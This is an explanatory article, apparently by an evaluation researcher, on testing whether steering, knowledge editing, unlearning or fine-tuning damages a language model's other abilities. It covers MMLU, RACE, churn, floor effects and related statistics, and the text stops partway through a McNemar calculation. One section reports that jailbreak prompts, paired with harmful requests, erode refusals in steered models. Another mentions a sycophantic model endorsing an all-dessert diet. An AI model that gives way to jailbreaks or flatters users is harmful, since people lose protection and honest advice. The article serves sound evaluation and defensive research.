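# Checking whether a targeted change to a language model damages its other abilities

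## Targeted interventions and the benchmarks used to check them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this using weights and activations. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same for every input. The activations are intermediate results that the model computes for each new input. Each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, and the model uses the final layer's vectors to make its prediction.

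Developers often want to change one thing about a finished model, such as a tendency to flatter users or an outdated fact, without training a new model. An *intervention* is a deliberate change of this sort to the model's weights or activations. Its *target* is the behaviour, fact or ability the developer means to change. A *side effect* is any change outside the target, harmful or helpful. *Specificity* is the degree to which an intervention changes only its target.

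Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that developers usually judge an intervention by its intended objective, although it can also shift a model's style, coherence or apparent persona. A *collateral check* tests abilities outside the target before and after the intervention. These checks are useful because the same weights and activations serve many abilities, so a change meant for one also affects the computation behind others, and how far the effects spread is hard to predict.

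### Four kinds of intervention

*Steering* leaves the weights alone. The developer adds a vector to the activations, or removes one, while the model runs. The method relies on an observation that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes: many recognisable behaviours and concepts, refusal and sentiment among them, correspond to directions in the space of activations. To find such a direction, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of its opposite. The steering vector *v* is the average difference between the activations at those two letters, taken at one chosen layer:

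*v* = average over all pairs of (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

While the model writes its reply, the program replaces each activation vector *x* at that layer with

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

where *α* is the *steering strength*. A negative *α* pushes away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues' example concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. A user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 7B called this a great idea; at strength −2 it declined to recommend the diet.

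*Knowledge editing* changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the example of a model that, after the edit, should treat the Eiffel Tower as standing in Rome. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a single weight matrix *W* as a memory that maps keys to values, in the account that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives. The key *k* is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject, here "Eiffel Tower". An optimisation procedure then searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when the matrix outputs it. Finally ROME adds a correction Δ to the matrix such that

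(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

The correction has rank one, so it can shift the matrix's output along only one direction. The target is correspondingly small. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change the same fact stated in reverse, starting from Seattle's landmark, which requires a second edit.

*Unlearning* removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest, usually by changing the model's weights. A *forget set*, typically a collection of texts or questions, specifies what to remove. A developer might fill it with papers on growing dangerous viruses, then train the model until it fails questions on that subject but still answers ordinary biology questions correctly.

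*Narrow fine-tuning* also changes the weights, by continuing the model's training on examples of a single task. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected about 2,000 extra questions in professional law and trained a small model, RoBERTa-base, on them. The model then answered 32.8% of the law test correctly. Because the training targeted accuracy on law, any change it caused in the model's accuracy on another subject, such as chemistry, would count as a side effect.

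### MMLU and RACE

MMLU stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. It is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional medicine. Students gathered its 15,908 questions by hand from free sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The test set proper holds 14,079 of them, at least 100 per subject, and five more per subject serve as worked examples to put in the prompt. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in every field would together reach about 89.8%. An invented item in the style of the economics questions:

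> A city caps rents below the level at which supply equals demand. What does the standard model predict?
> (A) A surplus of flats
> (B) A shortage of flats
> (C) No change in the market
> (D) A fall in the number of people looking for flats
>
> *Correct answer: B*

RACE tests reading. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, took it from English exams that teachers in China had written for pupils learning the language. It contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, again with four options each. The middle-school set comes from exams for ages 12 to 15 and the high-school set from exams for ages 15 to 18, with longer passages (about 353 words on average against 231) and a much larger vocabulary. Most of the questions were meant for training models. The test sets are far smaller: 1,436 middle-school questions and 3,498 high-school ones. An invented item:

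> On Fridays Mr Lin closed his bakery early and carried the unsold bread to the school down the road. His son asked why he did not sell it cheaply the next day. Mr Lin pointed to an old photograph of a thin boy in uniform. "I never forgot which day was Friday," he said.
>
> We can infer that Mr Lin \_\_\_.
> A. planned to give up his shop
> B. earned good money from the school
> C. had once gone hungry as a pupil
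> D. was angry with his son
>
> *Correct answer: C*

No sentence in that passage states the answer, which is typical of RACE questions. In a sample of 500, crowd workers judged that 59.2% needed some reasoning and only 15.8% could be answered by matching words. Crowd workers got 73.3% right. Lai and colleagues put the human ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions they found were unambiguous and had the correct answer marked.

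MMLU questions mostly require knowledge stored in the model's weights during training, while RACE passages supply nearly everything needed to answer their questions. An intervention could therefore remove much of a model's knowledge without changing its RACE score, or make it worse at following a story while barely changing its MMLU score.

### How software scores an answer

Test software can read a model's choice in two ways. One is by option probability. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop the most widely used test program, the LM Evaluation Harness, set out the calculation. For a prompt *x* and a candidate answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the software adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

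log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log p(*yᵢ* | *x* and the answer's earlier tokens)

The candidate with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. In the original MMLU procedure, the candidates are single letters. The prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, gives the question and its options, and ends with "Answer:". The software then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes other set-ups that compare the full text of the options, with or without listing them in the prompt first. Each additional token lowers the sum, so comparing full texts favours short options, and evaluators often divide by length to correct for this.

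The alternative is to let the model generate text and then look for an answer letter in it. Mai and Liang (2024) chose this method in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* because many commercial models no longer give outsiders the token probabilities. One difficulty was that Claude 3 replied to the standard prompt in whole sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

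The choice of scoring method can change the result of a collateral check. Option-probability scoring doesn't require the model to write anything, so a steered model that has started to ramble can keep its score. If the benchmark scores generated text instead, the same model may lose points even though its knowledge is intact, because the software can't find an answer letter to mark.

### The same test, before and after

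The basic check compares the model's performance before and after the intervention, using a fixed list of items with the same prompts and scoring. The *net change* is accuracy afterwards minus accuracy before. Some papers subtract the other way round. In SteerScope, the test suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a positive difference means damage. For example, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that steering took a small model from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 MMLU questions. The net change is −2.3 percentage points, about one standard error of the difference, so it is not a clear sign of harm.

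Everything except the intervention has to stay fixed because scores depend heavily on the details of the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports the results of running the same MMLU questions on the same model, LLaMA-65B, through three programs. Two gave 63.7% and 63.6%, while the third, an early version of the LM Evaluation Harness that compared whole answers instead of letters, gave 48.8%. A developer who took the "before" score from a publication and measured the "after" score with different software could find a 15-point loss that the intervention didn't cause. Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 58.6% on MMLU with one common prompt style and 48.3% with another. They also note that averaging over all questions gives a result several points away from averaging the 57 subject scores.

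The choice of questions also needs care, since few researchers run the whole of MMLU for every variant of an intervention. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) always uses the first five questions in each subject, so that every steering method is tested on the same ones. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten per subject at random, cut the options to two and reported the average probability of the right answer. Guessing then yields 50%, so the result is not comparable to a published MMLU score. It can still be used to check for damage if the score before the intervention was measured in the same way.

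Editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights, but a steering vector affects the model only while it is applied. A benchmark run without the vector would measure the original model again. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps the intervention running, at the same layers that produce the intended effect, while the model answers MMLU.

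### Why these two became the habit

A large part of MMLU's appeal is that it takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a steering vector, and researchers who can produce interventions that quickly want a check that is also quick. One pass through the model is enough to score an MMLU question when each option is a single letter. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and counted MMLU among the tests that need little compute. They ran it for all 500 of the concepts they steered towards, but ran more demanding tests, such as the mathematics test MATH, for only 50.

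Questions with four fixed options can also be marked automatically. Free text is hard to mark because a right answer can take many forms, and Biderman and colleagues observe that the best tools for recognising two sentences as equivalent are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

MMLU is also convenient. The LM Evaluation Harness includes it, and *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reuses its developers' code to look for side effects. RACE is just as easy to obtain. Inspect Evals' *RACE-H* gives a single command for running the high-school set in the UK government's test collection, and EvalScope's *RACE* documents both sets for another toolkit. MMLU is more common in steering research, though, and it suits the small open models that researchers tend to steer. The three models in the personalization study scored between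 61% and 71% before steering, far enough above guessing to leave plenty of room for a drop.

Finally, both exams test material far from most targets. Questions about microeconomics or a baker's generosity have no obvious link to sycophancy or the location of the Eiffel Tower, so a drop in the score looks like collateral damage rather than an intended effect. This is less clear when the target is itself academic. MMLU has sections on college biology and medical genetics, so a lower score there after unlearning dangerous virology might be partly intended. A drawback of testing such distant material is that an unchanged score proves little about abilities the exam leaves out. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two similar tests within a set limit, and found that the steered models could still get worse at things those tests did not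 cover.

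## Choosing which other abilities to test

No set of benchmarks covers everything a model can do, so an evaluator has to choose. A sensible order is to test abilities close to the target first, then unrelated ones, and then the close ones again under harder conditions.

The close neighbours are the abilities that would suffer if the intervention went a little too far. A developer who edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should ask it who built the tower and where the Louvre is. A developer who makes a model refuse fewer requests should check that it still refuses the dangerous ones. Tests of unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, show whether the damage is more general. Harder conditions could mean a manipulative user or a prompt that contains misleading text.

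Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, name each of these checks. *Control specificity* means that the model keeps its neighbouring abilities. *General specificity* means that it stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. *Robustness specificity* means that it also keeps the neighbouring abilities when conditions change, for example under attack. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight included some general check, two tested neighbouring abilities (one only partly), and none tested those abilities under harder conditions.

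### Damage that general benchmarks did not show

In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce overrefusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The control property was refusal of harmful requests. To test it under harder conditions, they combined 25 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, with 100 harmful requests, placing the jailbreak before the request. They measured general abilities with MMLU, the perplexity of the model's replies, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model answers in its own words.

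The table shows results, in percent, for three of the 20 combinations of model and method. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the replies for harmfulness, and the safety score is one minus that score.

| Model and steering method | Complies with harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 84 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
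| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | 94 | 55 | 47 | 87 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, partial orthogonalization | 93 | 54 | 47 | 94 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 84 | 62 | 19 | 88 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised steering vector | 88 | 33 | 2 | 93 | 55 |

Partial orthogonalization is designed to reduce false refusals while preserving true ones. It takes the direction for false refusals, subtracts the part that overlaps with the direction for true refusals, and removes the remaining direction from the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edited model passed every general check, and its small drop in safety on plain harmful requests was not statistically significant. Under jailbreaks, however, its safety score fell from 55 to 30. The linear probe, which uses a classifier's weights as its steering vector, did not change the MMLU score but more than halved safety under jailbreaks. Safety under jailbreaks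 fell in all 20 combinations, by between 5 and 30 points.

Goyal and Daumé found a likely cause in the activations. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and the model's activations for the disguised request are close to those for harmless ones. A vector that pushes the model towards complying with harmless requests therefore also pushes it towards complying with disguised harmful ones. The methods in the table already used harmful requests paired with refusals, or an explicit refusal direction, to build the vector. This preserved refusals of undisguised harmful requests fairly well but did little to preserve refusals of disguised ones.

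The other experiment produced the same pattern with steering meant to make models answer from the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. If the prompt states that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, the model should answer Duke, although Arkansas won. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with the average-difference method raised the share of such answers from 35% to 52%. MMLU rose from 55% to 62%, and accuracy without any supplied text barely changed (49% to 48%). But on questions where Goyal and Daumé supplied a true but irrelevant sentence, such as one about Kentucky's 1996 title, steering lowered accuracy from 46% to 25%.

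General benchmarks still belong in the check because they catch some damage. The Qwen model in the table lost almost half its MMLU score and nearly all of its GSM8K score, while its safety scores hardly worsened. Safety tests alone would have been misleading here, perhaps because a model that can no longer write coherently has trouble giving harmful help. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* also reports that steering a model against hallucination while it ran substantially reduced its MMLU accuracy.

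### Why MMLU and RACE cannot replace each other

An evaluator short of time may hope that one general benchmark will do. An older fine-tuning experiment shows the risk. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions about a passage, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints. After each task they tested the model on MMLU, six reasoning sets and both parts of RACE. They summarised the losses in a forgetting score:

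FG = (1/|*E*|) Σₑ (1/*N*) Σₘ (*R*₀ − *R*ₘ)/*R*₀ × 100%

*R*₀ is the accuracy on one part of a benchmark before the training, and *R*ₘ is the accuracy after task *m*. The formula averages the relative loss over all *N* = 5 stages, and then over the parts *e* of the benchmark *E*, such as RACE's middle-school and high-school sets. If accuracy starts at 40% and then falls to 36, 34, 32, 30 and 28%, the forgetting score is 20%, although the relative loss after the last task is 30%.

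| Model | MMLU before → after | MMLU forgetting score | RACE before → after | RACE forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8 |
| ALPACA-7B | 39.3 → 29.9 | 18.1 | 44.5 → 37.6 | 10.3 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 29.4 → 24.8 | 13.5 | 38.3 → 31.6 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3 → 24.1 | 34.6 | 41.4 → 27.6 | 31.7 |

BLOOMZ and ALPACA showed the same amount of forgetting on MMLU, but on RACE, a reading comprehension test, BLOOMZ's forgetting score was more than twice ALPACA's. Testing only on MMLU would have missed this difference. Part of the contrast between the benchmarks may come from the prompts, since Luo and colleagues included five solved examples in the MMLU prompts and none in the RACE prompts. But they used the same set-up for every model, so it does not by itself explain why BLOOMZ and ALPACA differed on RACE.

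Luo and colleagues also found a helpful side effect. The share of sentence pairs in which BLOOMZ-7.1B assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart fell from 65.8% to 60.6%. A check that covers only abilities the developer fears losing will miss changes like this.

### Floor effects

BLOOMZ finished at 25.6% on MMLU, and guessing alone would score 25%. Once a model is guessing, further damage can't lower its score, which is known as a *floor effect*. If Luo and colleagues had gone on to destroy the rest of BLOOMZ's knowledge, its MMLU score would have barely changed.

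The floor also distorts comparisons between benchmarks. BLOOMZ began only 8.1 points above chance on MMLU, so even total loss would have produced a relative drop of about 24%. On RACE it began 23.8 points above chance and could have dropped by 49%. A fairer measure is the share of the above-chance score that the model lost:

(*R*₀ − *R*)/(*R*₀ − *c*)

where *R* is the final accuracy and *c* the accuracy from guessing. By this measure BLOOMZ lost 92% on MMLU and 66% on RACE, which reverses the order that the forgetting scores suggest. ALPACA lost 66% and 35%. Correcting for chance does not make one benchmark a substitute for the other, though. BLOOM and LLaMA both ended at chance on MMLU, yet BLOOM kept about half of its above-chance score on RACE and LLaMA about a sixth.

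A floor can even create a misleading trend across model sizes. Luo and colleagues found that larger BLOOMZ models forgot more on MMLU, with forgetting scores rising from 9.5 at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4 at 7.1 billion. But all four sizes finished at the floor, between 23.8% and 25.6%. The smallest had started at 27.2% and had only about two points to lose, so the trend is weak evidence that size makes a model more forgetful. Luo and colleagues give the larger models' higher starting scores as a possible explanation.

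Sometimes a model scores zero because of how its answers are marked. Gemma 2 2B scored 0% on GSM8K before Goyal and Daumé steered it, so steering could not have lowered its score. The model often had the right answer but not in the format the software required. Goyal and Daumé marked the replies again more leniently and found that the steered and unsteered versions did about equally well. Without that second marking, Gemma's row of zero changes would have looked like evidence that steering was safe.

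### Ceiling effects and harder tests

The strongest models have the opposite problem. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes that they now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a curve to the best MMLU scores from 2020 to 2025, and the curve levels off at 94%. Some developers have stopped publishing MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

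A test on which a model scores 93% can miss damage because of a *ceiling effect*, meaning that most of the questions are too easy for the model. A mathematician who has missed a night's sleep will still get full marks on a primary-school arithmetic test. Similarly, an intervention can weaken a model's best work without making it fail questions far below its limit, even though its score has plenty of room to fall.

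*SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of telling a planning agent about its user's preferences. Each comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only the set-up, much as in a collateral check. The benchmark showed a clear difference in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, in three of the five with GPT-4o and in two of the five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude, both comparisons between set-ups that already scored near the maximum were inconclusive.

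Many popular tests are saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores can't be separated statistically. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, but larger tests were less saturated, since small differences are easier to detect with more questions.

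For strong models, evaluators in 2026 therefore turn to harder tests:

- **Knowledge and science.** MMLU-Pro is a successor to MMLU with more questions that need reasoning. GPQA Diamond asks expert-level science questions, although the same curve-fitting puts its ceiling at 92%, so it is filling up too. Humanity's Last Exam, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced, is harder still. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), it consists of questions that every model tested at its release had failed.
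- **Mathematics.** *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses recent papers from AIME, an American school competition, along with the harder APEX problems.
- **Practical computer work.** The same study uses SWE-Bench (repairing real software), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a command line) and CyBench (security exercises).
- **Fresh questions.** LiveBench adds new problems every month, which makes it less likely that a model has met them in training.

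A strong model needs tests from several of these groups. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by the research group Epoch AI, gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability. The model scores 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

If a test is too hard, the model's score starts so low that it has little room to fall. The best model scores only 12% on the benchmark that *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) released in November, and a weaker model would start near zero. The test has to suit the model, and MMLU still suits the small models that most steering researchers use.

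If no harder test exists, an evaluator can look at how the model reached its correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gave a judging model pairs of transcripts from questions the tested models had answered correctly. The judge's comparisons predicted how well those models would do on harder questions, with 5.3 times less error than assuming each was as able as the average earlier model. The method underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked in a new way. The paper used it to compare different models, and nobody has yet shown that it can detect whether an intervention has damaged a model.

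### Multiple choice, generated answers and perplexity

How a test obtains its answers also limits the damage it can reveal. Scoring by the probability the model assigns to each answer letter doesn't test its free-form writing, which is what most users ask for. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, observe that researchers have studied steering mostly on multiple-choice and toy tasks, and have left free-form writing largely unexplored.

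Tests that require generated answers are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice tests. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to write several steps and keep them consistent, so the test can expose a loss of coherence that a single-letter answer would hide. However, a lower score is harder to interpret because it may reflect only formatting, as with Gemma. Reading a few dozen of the failed replies is usually enough to identify the cause.

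Perplexity needs no questions at all. For a text of *T* tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log p(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity can reveal damage that doesn't lower MMLU accuracy. When Goyal and Daumé used a method called ReFT-r1 to make Qwen 2.5 7B rely more on supplied text, its MMLU accuracy went from 62% to 63%, while the perplexity of its replies rose from about 3.8 to 14.8.

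However, low perplexity doesn't prove that a model writes well, since repeating one stock phrase also produces very predictable text. Goyal and Daumé therefore measured perplexity on replies to neutral requests, because on harmful requests a model could have got a very good score by writing "I cannot answer" every time. Another precaution is to measure perplexity on a fixed human-written text, so that the model can't improve its score by writing something blander. Neither method tests whether the model's statements are true.

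### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks give the model one attempt at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a single attempt conceals, using 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the model answers each question repeatedly.

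The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of question variants counted only if the model answered consistently correctly across variants and repeated tries. Among all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

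Kelly and colleagues compared released models and did not test interventions, but the same lesson applies to interventions. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 97% of the time, and an intervention lowers this to 95%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of four correct answers in a row falls from 89% to 81%. A user who relies on the model for a long series of small tasks will notice the difference, even though the single-try score fell by only two points. Testing each question several times also separates the questions a model answers reliably from those it sometimes gets right by luck.

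Repeating a test helps only if the answers can vary. When MMLU and RACE are scored by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, the result is normally the same each time, so the evaluator has to vary the question instead, for example by rewording it or reordering the options.

### A test set for one intervention

Suppose a developer steers Llama 3.1 8B away from sycophancy by subtracting a sycophancy vector while it runs. The target test would be whether the model still agrees with users who are wrong. The collateral check could consist of the following:

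| Test | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Users who state a correct opinion | A model pushed too far may contradict everyone. |
| Users who correct a real mistake by the model | Giving way to a good argument looks much like giving way to flatter, and the vector may suppress both. |
| Users who are grieving and ask for no facts | Sycophantic examples tend to be warm as well as agreeable, so the vector may remove kindness too. |
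| Correct users who are rude, hesitant or ten turns into a conversation | This repeats the closest neighbour under harder conditions. |
| Harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks | Goyal and Daumé found large losses under jailbreaks where plain requests showed little change. |
| MMLU, scored by letter | It covers broad knowledge, and an unsteered score of about 55% leaves room to move. |
| RACE, high-school set | Reading can deteriorate much more or much less than MMLU suggests. |
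| GSM8K, with written working | The model has to stay coherent over several steps. |
| Perplexity on fixed articles and on replies to neutral requests | It can reveal damaged prose that answer letters do not show. |

The developer should run the unsteered model first and replace any test on which it scores close to chance or close to the maximum. Humanity's Last Exam is a poor choice because a model of this size would score near the bottom of the scale even before steering. To check whether the steered model has become less consistent, the developer should run each conversation, harmful request and GSM8K problem four times and also try a few rewordings. The developer will have to write the conversation tests, since no ready-made benchmark exists for them, but they are worth the effort because they cover the abilities that a poorly targeted sycophancy vector is most likely to damage.

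## Comparing scores before and after

A collateral check produces two sets of marked answers to the same questions. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 MMLU questions on a model before and after steering it, and accuracy falls from 62% to 60%. The net change is −2.0 percentage points. To see what lies behind that figure, the evaluator sorts the questions by whether the model answered them correctly each time:

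| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Steering broke 80 correct answers and repaired 60 wrong ones. Each of these 140 questions is a *flip*, and *churn* is the share of questions that flip in either direction. If *b* answers break and *c* recover among *N* questions, then

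churn = (*b* + *c*)/*N* = (80 + 60)/1,000 = 14%

net change = (*c* − *b*)/*N* = (60 − 80)/1,000 = −2.0 points

An intervention that broke 20 answers and repaired none would have the same net change but a churn of only 2%. Someone who saw only the two accuracies couldn't tell these interventions apart.

Gains make up for losses for a user who cares only about the average score, but not for one who needs particular facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. A developer who claims that steering changed nothing else has to account for all 140 changed results, including the 60 improvements.

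### Flips in compressed models

Most of the evidence on flips comes from compression, which reduces the memory or compute a model needs by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure of what compression changes. They tested six ways of storing weights and activations with fewer bits on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When they removed a model's last layers, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, while flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

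In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median size of the net change, which was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but 128 of these contained flips. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 high-school geography questions, compression broke 34 correct answers and repaired 34 wrong ones, so accuracy stayed at 42.9% although a third of the results had changed. Equal counts can easily arise by chance on such a short test, and Singh does not treat the case as typical.

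Compression differs from steering and editing because the developer wants no behaviour to change. The arithmetic still carries over, since it needs only two models and a shared list of questions. But the five-to-one ratio may not carry over, because Singh's comparisons cover whatever people chose to publish, and the balance between losses and gains depends on how an intervention disturbs the model.

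### Why losses and gains nearly balance

A disturbance can repair about as many answers as it breaks, even though a correct answer on a four-option test can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one correct option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap is smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, it averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

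On a test with 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, those rates would make 30 of the correct answers wrong and change 53 of the wrong answers. If the model chose among the other three options at random, about 18 of the 53 would become correct. The actual share is usually higher, because the model doesn't assign the other options equal probability. The gains can therefore offset most of the losses.

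This explanation treats compression as random noise. A steering vector pushes the activations in one chosen direction, and fine-tuning moves the weights towards one task, so either could break many more answers than it repairs. The evaluator has to count both the broken answers and the repaired ones.

Perplexity can conceal changes in the same way. If an intervention makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, the effects can cancel in the average. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting *KL divergence*, which measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's:

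KL = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log( *p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*) )

Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability the original model gives token *v* at position *t*, *q*ₜ(*v*) is the changed model's probability, and *T* is the number of positions. The sum over tokens at each position is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel.

KL divergence is harder to interpret than a count of flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered models with their originals and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For one model on one set of texts, the count grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changed tokens. But with a different model and set of texts, the same divergence could mean up to four times as many changes. An evaluator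 can use KL divergence to compare interventions on the same model and texts, but should not compare values from different studies.

### Flips that the intervention did not cause

Even an unchanged model produces some churn. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Switching to different software, a different type of chip or a single chip raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Results flip because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and tiny rounding differences accumulate until a close decision changes. An evaluator should run the original model twice and report its churn as a baseline.

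Kübler and colleagues also object to judging a model by churn alone. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same churn, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, while the second had lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain. A rule that rejects any model with churn above 5% would have rejected both. However, Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with more flips did worse in open-ended conversation, even when their benchmark accuracy had held up. High churn is thus a good reason to test further, though it doesn't show that the model got worse.

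Lucky guesses cause flips too. Harmon and colleagues, who study what models forget during later training, subtract an estimate of these. They suppose that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among *k* options. Random guesses are wrong *k* − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy *A* gets a share (1 − *A*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions right by luck. The expected share of losses due to luck is then

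*F*(chance) = (1 − *A*₀)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *A*₁)

where *A*₀ is accuracy before the intervention and *A*₁ is accuracy after it. Their example is a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test. If all the flips are losses, the raw loss is 10 points. The lucky share before the intervention is 20%/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying by the 30% of answers that are wrong afterwards gives 2 points. The corrected loss is therefore 8 points, not the 6 that Harmon and colleagues state.

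The formula holds only if guesses before and after the intervention are independent, which is doubtful when the intervention is slight. A lightly steered model that guessed B before will usually guess B again, so few lucky answers are lost and the formula subtracts too much. In the steering example, it would subtract 5.1 points as luck from both the 8.0 points of losses and the 6.0 points of gains, because the expected numbers of lucky losses and lucky gains are equal. The raw counts should therefore always appear next to the corrected ones.

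### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The usual significance test for paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If the intervention had no effect on accuracy, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test measures how surprising a split of 80 to 60 would then be:

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 20²/140 = 2.86

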